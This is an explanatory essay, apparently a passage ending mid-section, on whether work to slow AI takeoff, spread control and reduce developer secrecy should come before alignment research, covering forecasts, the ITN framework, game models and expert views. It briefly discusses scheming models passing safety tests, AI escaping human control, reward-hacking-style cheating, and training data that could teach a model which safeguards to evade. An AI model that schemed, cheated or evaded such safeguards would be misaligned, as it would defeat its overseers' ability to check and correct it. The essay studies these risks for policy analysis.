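# Interventions on AI takeoff speed, concentration and secrecy: how tractable they are, and whether they should come before research

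## The three features and how interventions are compared

Takeoff speed, concentration and secrecy are features of how companies and governments develop artificial intelligence (AI). Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Concentration is how few actors control the leading AI systems and the computing power, or compute, behind them. Secrecy is how much developers withhold about their systems' abilities, their methods and their internal use of AI. People who work on the risks of AI disagree about whether trying to change these features does more good than technical research on the systems themselves. Part of the disagreement is factual, such as whether a government could slow AI companies down if it tried, and the rest is about whether slowing them down would help.

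All three features were in the news in the autumn of 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that by October Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. This bears on takeoff speed because METR attributed much of the increase in speed to AI helping with the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters. Their support showed how concentrated AI development was, since these three companies and Anthropic could between them slow much of the field. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration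 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of secrecy, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Takeoff speed, timelines and the choice of measure

Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with timelines. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* explains that timelines concern when roughly human-level AI arrives, while takeoff speed concerns what happens afterwards. Forecasts often contain both. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The date of the first milestone is a timeline, and the gap between the two milestones is part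 of takeoff.

Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can disagree about takeoff speed merely because they measure takeoff from different starting points. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined takeoff as the passage from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, finds both terms vague. She observes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they expect.

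Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the same feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect hardly any acceleration.

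Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures capability more directly. Its main metric is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) uses economic growth instead, and defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano argued for a slow takeoff on the ground that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

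These measures can give different results. In an example from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output stays fixed, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI output climbs from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that climb starts, AI output is about 1% of human output. Over those four years the economy grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, which compounds to slightly less than a doubling. This takeoff narrowly counts as fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew at a steady rate throughout. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic output as a measure of takeoff speed.

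Capability measures can also mislead. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. Anyone who claims that a policy would slow takeoff therefore needs to say which measure of speed they mean. For example, a rule that kept AI out of hospitals and law firms would hold down economic output for a while but might not slow progress inside AI labs.

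### Measures of concentration and secrecy

CeSIA's word for concentration is polarity. In a unipolar takeoff one system or organisation pulls decisively ahead, and in a multipolar one several advance together. Concentration can be measured by company, by country or by who owns the compute, and each measure gives a different result. A merger between two American developers would raise concentration by company but not by country. If the United States cut China off from advanced chips, control would become more concentrated by country, though the number of leading companies might not change for years. Compute ownership complicates the measurement further, because a developer that rents its chips depends on whoever owns them, however good its models are.

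Secrecy can also be divided into secrecy about abilities, internal use and methods, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. On abilities, the public learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models, with training runs completed between July and October, and that its benchmark scores had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. On internal use, the Indian Express reported that in informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The methods stayed secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had chosen not to share exactly what was driving the speed-up.

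Secrecy about methods makes speed harder to measure. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, writes that some critics at rival companies faulted METR's study for a lack of empirical rigour, which he attributes in good part to Anthropic's redactions. Because METR had seen evidence that its critics had not, neither side could settle the matter in public.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

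People who want to compare ways of doing good often use a framework with three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find good causes for donors, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out the factors as ratios:

- Importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in effort
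- Neglectedness = proportional increase in effort / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three features cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

Importance alone does little to show which intervention is better. For example, a donor with $1 million might have to choose between campaigning for a treaty that would slow takeoff and funding work on a test that detects deception by AI models.

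| | Treaty to slow takeoff | Test for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point of the problem solved | 1,000 units | 50 units |
| Percentage points solved per 1% more effort | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Increase in effort from an extra $1 million | 1% | 5% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 unit | 25 units |

The treaty addresses a problem twenty times as important, but the same money does only 1/25 as much good there. If the treaty's tractability were 0.03 instead of 0.001, $1 million would do 30 units of good, and the treaty would be the better use of the money. Nobody has measured tractability for any real treaty on AI. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives ageing as a similar real example. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of ill health by some estimates, and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists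 think it is very hard to solve.

An argument from Cotton-Barratt suggests that the plausible range of tractability is narrower than one might expect. Let z be the resources that people have spent on a problem so far, and p the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. If the difficulty of the problem is uncertain and spread evenly between z and y on a logarithmic scale, then tractability is roughly p / ln(y/z). If there is an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a thousandfold, tractability is 0.5/6.9, or about 0.07. If tenfold growth is enough for an even chance, it is 0.5/2.3, or about 0.22. A hundredfold difference in the effort required therefore changes tractability only by a factor of three. Thomas Kwa reaches a related conclusion in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*.

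Cotton-Barratt's result fails if success is close to impossible or would take far more effort than people could make soon, and Kwa makes an exception for problems with no feasible plan of attack. If critics are right that nobody can slow the leading AI companies, structural change falls under these exceptions, and the importance of the problem is not enough reason to pursue such change.

Lizka Vaintrob, in *ITN 201*, warns of further mistakes that are easy to make with broad and speculative problems. One is to take the importance of a whole problem but count only a narrow slice of the work on it. Someone who values "less concentrated AI" as highly as averting a global dictatorship, but counts only the nonprofit staff with that phrase in their job descriptions, will badly overstate how neglected the problem is, because competition regulators, rival companies and open-source developers also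 affect concentration. Another mistake is to assume that a particular approach could solve the entire problem. Vaintrob suggests that it is sometimes better to drop the framework and estimate what a specific intervention would do. That seems better for treaties, disclosure laws and limits on compute, and the three factors are then most useful for checking what the estimate has left out.

### When the sign of the effect is unknown

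Using the product of three ratios means assuming that solving the problem is good. Hardly anyone thinks that a successful programme against malaria would make the world worse. But 80,000 Hours notes that some people reject the assumption for economic growth, which they believe is not good at all because of its side effects. Takeoff speed, concentration and secrecy are more like growth than malaria in this respect, because informed people disagree about which direction is better.

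At the higher tractability, $1 million spent on the treaty does 30 units of good. If slowing takeoff could instead do 30 units of harm, a donor who is 60% confident that slower is better should expect 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30, or 6 units of good. To match the 25 units from the test for deception, the donor would have to be about 92% confident. Below 50% confidence, the expected value is negative, and greater tractability increases the expected harm.

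It is unclear whether delaying AI would reduce risk or increase it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is likelier if human-level AI comes soon, partly because coordination is easier while there are few leading laboratories. If so, delaying human-level AI could make the eventual takeoff faster and more dangerous. A pause might also create a compute overhang, a build-up of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump once the pause ends, although CeSIA records the reply that chip makers would produce fewer chips if data centres stopped buying them. In the model presented in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, early arrival can go with a gentler takeoff, but speeding up AI through more investment will probably make the takeoff faster.

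Whether a delay helps or hurts can even depend on its length. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth about 30–50% more if timelines are medium than if they are short, and 55–90% more than if they are long. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a delay from short to medium timelines would help, but a further delay to long timelines would hurt. One reason long timelines look worse is that the years just before superintelligence may carry a high risk of war between great powers. The figures rest on judgement and compare whole scenarios, so they do not directly measure what a policy of delay would achieve.

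Concentration raises the same difficulty. CeSIA points out that a single leader is a single point of failure, but that coordination is easier among fewer actors and many rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up. On secrecy, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them by arguing that publication could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged his commercial interest in that conclusion, but the concern does not depend on his motives.

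The three features also affect one another. A fast takeoff favours a single winner because rivals have little time to catch up. CeSIA suggests that secretive development also favours a single winner, while openness helps others keep pace. A law that forced companies to publish their methods might therefore reduce secrecy and concentration but speed up takeoff. Anyone judging such a law has to weigh all three effects together.

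### Structural interventions, safety research and capability research

A structural intervention is an action meant to change takeoff speed, concentration or secrecy. Examples are a cap on the compute used to train AI systems, a competition case against a leading developer, and a duty to report the abilities of unreleased models. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. Capability research is technical work on making them more capable. The categories differ by purpose, but one piece of work can have several purposes or unintended effects.

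Evaluations are the clearest example of overlap. A test that shows when a model deceives its users is safety research. When outsiders test unreleased models and publish the results, they also reduce secrecy. METR's study may also affect speed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold: AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. An outside estimate of how close Anthropic is to this threshold puts pressure on it to act. But a detailed account of what caused the acceleration would also give competitors useful capability research.

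Security against theft also has mixed effects. Protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states, but it also preserves the position of the company that holds them. Safety research can also advance capabilities, since customers will give more work to a model that reliably follows instructions. So choosing between structural interventions and research mostly means deciding where to put the next dollar or year of work, and some of the best options may be both.

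The debate has three main positions. The first is that slowing takeoff, spreading control more widely or reducing secrecy should come before further research, because research will not produce useful results in time if development stays as fast, concentrated and secret as it is. Lifland and colleagues take this view of speed and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The second is that research should come first, because outsiders can do little to change these features, or do not know in which direction to change them, whereas better technical methods would help in almost any future. The third is that development should in some respects become faster, more centralised or more secret, for example so that a careful developer can keep its lead over a reckless one.

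## The case for changing speed, concentration and secrecy first

The view that structural interventions should come before research began as an argument about speed. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that people argued much more about how fast takeoff would be than about how fast they should want it to be. Both preferred a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, mainly because it would help safety research.

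### More safety work, and better aimed

Researchers in 2014 did not know what form advanced AI would take. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on risks to humanity's survival, called this problem nearsightedness in another essay that year for the Global Priorities Project. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe and then find that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to study the actual threat, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought could make the research several times more valuable.

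A slow takeoff would also bring far more people into safety work. Once the public saw the danger as imminent, support for this work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total could grow to perhaps hundreds of times what researchers had done before. That figure is a guess from a single comparison, but the argument would still hold for a tenfold increase, which is far more than one donor or one career could add. Some research has to happen in sequence, so people who join late cannot fully make up for the lack of an early start, but a slower takeoff also leaves time for more of those steps.

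Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded from this that people with any chance to influence takeoff should push for a slow one, but that technical researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. These recommendations seem to conflict.

The advice to researchers follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the world does 1,000 person-years of safety work before the critical moment in a fast takeoff and 200,000 in a slow one, and that a 1% increase in the total does the same amount of good in either case. Ten extra person-years add 1% in the fast case and 0.005% in the slow case. Work that helps only in a fast takeoff is then the better choice unless a slow takeoff is more than 200 times as likely as a fast one.

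The advice on strategy is different because strategy can change which kind of takeoff happens. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, and let F and S be the chances of a good outcome under a fast and a slow takeoff. The overall chance of a good outcome is pF + (1 − p)S. Research aimed at a fast takeoff raises F, while a structural intervention lowers p. If F is 40% and S is 70%, moving ten percentage points of probability from fast to slow raises the overall chance by three points. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy sets p to 1, which rules out this gain.

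In one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples, the two questions can lead to opposite conclusions. AI modelled on the brain would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal design, so anyone who assumes a fast takeoff should oppose building it. But being harder to understand might also make it worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested that people should perhaps prefer it for that reason.

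Ord still holds much of this view. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that people who dismiss an agreement between the United States and China assume the dangers will stay abstract, whereas gradual progress would make them visible. He favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for ending it. But he wants a portfolio of work that allows for transformative AI arriving next year or after 2040, so he has not concluded that everybody should leave technical research.

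### Delay as a multiplier of research

In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez applied the general argument to career advice. They had been telling nearly every technically able person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but they now thought more alignment researchers should work on "buying time". Much of this work would delay human-level AI, which would change timelines rather than takeoff speed. But the time they valued most comes just before someone builds the most dangerous systems.

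Their main argument is that delay gives every researcher more time. A researcher who spends a year on alignment adds one year of work. If there are 300 alignment researchers, delaying dangerous AI by a month adds 25 years. Some of that time goes to the best researchers, who they guess may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research, though they were already revising that calculation.

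A month gained by slowing AI development is worth more late than early. In one example, a company is about to deploy a model that would become transformative, but a test shows that the model is misaligned. The company stops and warns its rivals. By then, AI safety has more researchers than ever, and they know more about the problem and the design of the systems they have to make safe. They may also have capable AI assistants, which could make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. A general slowdown that starts earlier gives the field time to grow and to do research in which each step builds on the last, but researchers would still lack these assistants and would not know the final design. By this reasoning, the best use of effort now may be to prepare for a later slowdown.

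The paper also argued from comparative advantage. It claimed that a few people produce most of the value in alignment research, because the work demands original ideas and a tolerance for long periods of confusion. Buying time relies on more common skills, such as running conventional experiments and explaining existing ideas well. The paper suggested that people can often tell after six to twelve months of trying whether they have a reasonable chance of doing exceptional alignment work, and that those who do should continue. It recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from an estimated 20% or so in 2022.

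This is a smaller change than it sounds, because much of the work they had in mind is technical. Their examples include Beth Barnes's project to test models for dangerous behaviour, which later became METR, and papers that show in real systems how an AI can learn a goal its designers didn't intend. They expected such work to delay AI by convincing people at the leading labs that alignment is hard. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, adds policies for the labs, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it if it comes close to building AGI first.

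Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the essay, replied that most people who followed its advice would make things worse. He argued that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want a part in building it, and that campaigners are tempted to exaggerate. He was considering work of this kind himself, but he objected to sending a whole community into it. If he is right, the comparative advantage argument is much weaker, because the ordinary researchers the essay urged to switch are the ones he expected to do damage. *Ways to buy time*, by the same authors, agreed with many of his concerns and warned that several of its proposals could backfire.

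Larsen thought the strongest objection was that delay might hand the lead to somebody more reckless, because the labs most willing to listen are the most careful ones. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, and they preferred measures that slow the whole field. They thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment, so they would accept a lower chance that the eventual winner uses a solution in exchange for a better chance that one exists.

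Whether that trade is worth making depends on the chance that someone finds a solution multiplied by the chance that the winner uses it. Suppose delay lowers the chance of use from 50% to 35%. If it also raises the chance of finding a solution from 20% to 40%, the product rises from 10% to 14%. If a solution was already likely, and delay raises its chance only from 70% to 80%, the product falls from 35% to 28%. The case for delay therefore depends on the belief that alignment is very hard and that current approaches are unlikely to work. Someone more hopeful about research has more reason to worry about which company is in front.

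### The option that people dismissed

Much of the resistance to slowing down AI rests on a belief that it cannot work. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction had rejected the idea almost without analysis. She said they would happily spend a decade trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to try to coordinate the people building the dangerous kind. She objected to judging the two tasks by such different standards of ambition, but did not claim that slowing down was easier.

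Grace listed valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and genetic modification. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with different cultures often became cautious about the same technologies, and with human genetic modification they did so without any explicit agreement. These cases refute the claim that economic pressure always overcomes such concerns. They are much weaker evidence about how far a campaign could slow AI, because Grace chose them as examples of restraint and few of the technologies promised a decisive advantage over rivals.

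Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race in the game-theoretic sense. In her simplest model, each of two players chooses whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then changes the rules so that if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units, either for certain or with a probability of one half. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

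| What the players do | Arms race | Building means certain ruin | Building means a 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If ruin is certain, building is always worse. At a 50% chance of ruin, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects it. With these payoffs, a player whose rival holds back will prefer to hold back too only if the chance of ruin exceeds 45%. That threshold is high because ruin is a loss of only ten units. If the loss were 1,000 units, a chance of about 1% would be enough. Grace stressed that the numbers are invented, and claimed only that nobody should assume an arms race without checking.

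The weak point in this argument is that the players act on what they believe. Carlsmith, who makes the same argument about copying with the example of two countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), adds that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the others do. Grace was fairly optimistic about persuasion. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Overall, she could imagine going either way on slowing AI in the near term, but leaned towards trying.

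### Restraint as a part of safety

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, names capability restraint as one of three "security factors" in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The other two factors are safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is.

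Carlsmith explains how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together using two limits. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where parts of the floor are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch for seeing it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

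Good research may not be enough if capabilities grow faster than the safety range. If both grow by one step a year, a developer can stay within the range. If automated research raises capability growth to three steps a year, the same safety team falls behind even though its work is just as good. AI can speed up safety research too, and Carlsmith puts much of his hope in that, but he points out that AIs doing the research also need time. In his view, people who admit that survival might require a slowdown but refuse to prepare for one have accepted that, if it does, "our plan is to die".

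Carlsmith wants governments and companies to "build the brakes", so they could slow down if the evidence called for it. A single company could use a lead over its rivals to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. National regulation could slow all the companies in a country together, and he is relatively optimistic about it. Agreement between rival countries is harder, but he thinks a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years.

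Carlsmith nevertheless rejects the most extreme version of the position. He attributes a similar view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think people should stop trying to align AI, halt its development and make humans smarter first. Carlsmith thinks that technical work could make a meaningful difference in many plausible futures, with or without a slowdown. Larsen and colleagues likewise wanted about half of alignment researchers to stay where they were.

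### Whether developers use the research

The argument extends to concentration and secrecy because research does nothing until developers apply it. Holden Karnofsky had proposed a list of safety measures for a lab close to building transformative AI. Larsen and colleagues guessed that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, there was about a 20% chance that the lab would use any given measure on the list. They made this guess in 2022 about only two companies, but the implication is general. Raising the chance of use from 20% to 40% would double the expected value of every such measure that researchers had already developed, and one more discovery is unlikely to add that much.

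Concentration affects how many organisations have to adopt a safety measure, which is why Grace could hope that persuading ten leaders would be enough. But if a sole leader declines to adopt one, nobody else can make up for it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw advantages in the many competing systems that a slow takeoff would probably produce, though they thought it unclear whether such a world would be better overall.

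One of Grace's models shows how much can depend on whether rivals share safety work. A player faces an opponent who puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety. Unsafe AI carries only a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future, and the opponent would make somewhat worse use of victory than the player. If the player puts everything into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but this is still its best choice in the model because the opponent gets half the benefit of its safety work. If the opponent got none of the benefit, putting everything into safety would mean giving up the race and achieving nothing. Real developers can adopt each other's safety methods only if they know about them and can fit them to their own systems, which is harder when each company keeps its work secret.

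Secrecy about AI abilities could also remove the main benefit of a slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to greatly increase safety work because people outside the field would see the danger coming. If a company keeps its most advanced systems for internal use, takeoff could last for years without alarming anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo has given a similar warning about secret development. Outsiders would also be unable to tell when to slow development down.

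But the same people often want more secrecy about methods. Google's description of its PaLM language model included a technique that made the model about 15% faster, and Larsen and colleagues cited it as an example of what labs should keep secret, because publishing it let everyone else use it. These people therefore want labs to be open about abilities and safety measures, but not about how to make AI more capable.

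Speed, concentration and secrecy are hard to change separately in practice. Carlsmith imagines a company having to convince a neutral regulator that its next system is safe before building it. The evidence might include the company's most valuable technical secrets. A national regulator could plausibly protect them, as regulators do in other industries. If the regulator were an international body with Chinese staff, Americans would fear that everything it saw would reach China, and any leaked methods could speed up covert projects and shorten the slowdown. One option is to share the secrets openly, but the leading country would have to give up its technical lead. Another is to put development under a single project, which would increase concentration. Comprehensive proposals such as AI 2040: Plan A therefore have to deal with all three features together.

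### What the position has to assume

Everything above assumes that AI might escape human control and that extra time would reduce this danger. Larsen and colleagues stated that they expected AGI within 5 to 15 years and thought alignment was unlikely to happen by default. If alignment turns out to be easy, extra time will help little. If it is so hard that people cannot solve it even with AI's help, a delay of a few years only postpones the outcome, and the argument instead favors a very long halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. A short slowdown is most valuable if the difficulty of alignment is between these extremes.

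Carlsmith judges whether a year of delay is worthwhile by comparing how much it reduces the risk from misaligned AI with the risks that continue in the meantime. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year from all causes and that other catastrophes pose a risk to civilisation of about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence ended both, delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. A delay in which nobody makes progress on reducing the risk would fail this test, however high the risk is.

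The position also requires that work on speed, concentration and secrecy be tractable. Grace's cases suggest that societies can hold a technology back, but they do not show how much one more person or dollar would help. A slowdown has to affect reckless developers as well as careful ones, or Larsen's objection applies. For concentration and secrecy, defenders of the position must also know whether to increase or reduce them.

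Finally, structural work should come first in time, as well as in importance, only if there is a reason not to wait. *The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI's governance team, examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. Carlsmith expects some change in the other direction, since political will may grow as AI starts to affect people's lives directly. If governments become more willing to restrain AI but less able to, early work should focus on keeping a later slowdown possible, for example by tracking who owns advanced chips. The case for acting now is weaker if governments could build these controls just as easily after the danger had become obvious.

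## The case for putting research first

Someone can accept that fast, concentrated and secret AI development is dangerous and still think the next researcher or donor should focus on something else. This view is easiest to hold for people who expect ordinary technical methods to succeed. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had seen no compelling argument that AI will turn catastrophically against people by default. He was not speaking for Google.

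Shah agrees that developers could easily make the mistake of rewarding AI systems for deceiving them, which is a common reason to expect catastrophe. But he expects companies to train AI on tasks that last a week or a month at most, which would most naturally teach it to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. He can't rule out that short-term cheating will grow into long-term ambition, and he gives little weight to the good behaviour of current models, which are still easy to supervise. He is more reassured that researchers can start early on the hard problems, such as overseeing a system whose arguments they struggle to follow.

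### Whose agreement each approach needs

A treaty or a compute cap works only if governments and rich companies act against what they take to be their interests. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and international security, concluded that states are often reluctant to limit their technical capabilities, especially when international competition is intense. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) adds that countries have different needs, so no single speed suits them all. Many poorer countries would suffer if AI spread either too quickly or too slowly. It predicts that agreements to slow AI everywhere will fail because of these differences and because companies would resist.

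Researchers can produce a result without anyone else's cooperation. If a slowdown requires four developers to agree, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the slowdown has about a 6% chance of happening. If each developer instead has a 50% chance of adopting a new safety method, two will adopt it on average, making their own systems safer. This comparison overstates the advantage of research, because developers are more likely to slow down if they see others doing so, and because one reckless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

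Someone also has to put the research to use. Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies on safety at AI Lab Watch, thinks Google DeepMind's safety team already has good plans and that the bigger obstacle is getting the company's leaders to accept moderately costly measures. Defenders of research can reply that research makes such measures cheaper, and that no campaign is needed to get a company to adopt a measure that costs it almost nothing.

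Public promises are a weak substitute for agreement. Shah thinks companies can drop them whenever they like, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version used "commit" much more freely than later ones. He also thinks many promises would be the wrong ones. Two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since reversed, because such data might teach a model how a malicious AI behaves and which safeguards it has to evade. A binding promise to add this research would have committed companies to a practice now considered a mistake.

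Shah would rather have independent evaluators with deep access to a company who publish what they find, with some redactions. This is a structural intervention because it reduces secrecy, but it depends more on technical skill and attention to detail than on public pressure.

### How advocacy can backfire

Shah made a sharper version of this case in 2022, in his comments on *Ways to buy time*. He thought about half of the actions it listed would do more harm than good if people did them badly, and that people probably were doing them badly. He liked the other half, but thought people should do them by joining the safety and governance teams at AI companies, which were already doing this work and knew which measures were feasible.

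His evidence was an informal experiment in which he asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment. Only two gave one that he didn't consider clearly flawed. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, mostly did what users wanted when it was able to, and people commonly had no good explanation of why a larger version would be different. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test.

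Shah doubted that it would help to convince AI researchers of the danger with flawed arguments, because people with false beliefs about a problem tend to work on useless solutions. He expected public demonstrations of AI misbehaviour to go wrong in a similar way, since the most viral demonstration would shape the debate, not the most accurate one. Published criticism of the labs' alignment plans might only persuade machine-learning researchers that people working on alignment disagree too much to be worth listening to.

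Another commenter, also an alignment researcher, objected that the labs have much less control than the essay assumed, because if one lab withholds a model, somebody else soon releases an equally good one for free. He thought campaigners should talk to regulators and AI users, and that anyone worried about a particular lab should approach its managers instead of its researchers.

Shah said that hundreds of people couldn't usefully do this work, not that nobody could do it well. One reply was that people could learn to make a convincing case within a few months if they tried. Another was that a general sense that the risk is real has value even if most people who share it can't defend it in detail. His test was whether an argument satisfied one expert, which is a poor guide to whether it would persuade a legislator. He also worked at one of the companies whose teams he recommended. But his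 objection about quality applies to any plan to move a large share of a field into advocacy, including the one Larsen and colleagues had proposed.

### What a pause needs from research

Restraint depends on research both when it starts and when it ends. To start, a developer needs evidence of danger. In the example from Larsen and colleagues, a company stops because a test shows that its model is misaligned, but somebody has to invent that test first. The pauses of 2026 followed alarming incidents with AI agents, but relying on incidents is a bad plan if the first serious one could do irreversible harm.

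Laws also need research first. In his comment on the original essay by Larsen and colleagues, Oliver Habryka predicted that legally requiring AI systems to be transparent would probably make them less transparent, because badly designed rules would do little to help anyone understand what happens inside the systems.

At the end of a pause, somebody has to show that it is safe to continue. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, says this would take an accurate estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's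 internal workings, and then judge how much weight to give the results.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets a scheming model pass, that chance rises to about 5%. A government that stopped AI development tomorrow would still need research on how to make such judgements before it could responsibly let development restart.

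This shows that restraint needs research, but it doesn't settle which should come first. The research also takes time, and a pause might be the only way to get that time.

### Research done by AI

One argument for delay in section two was that a slow takeoff would give many more people time to join safety work. AI might supply that extra labour without the delay. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", because Anthropic has many more promising directions than people to pursue them.

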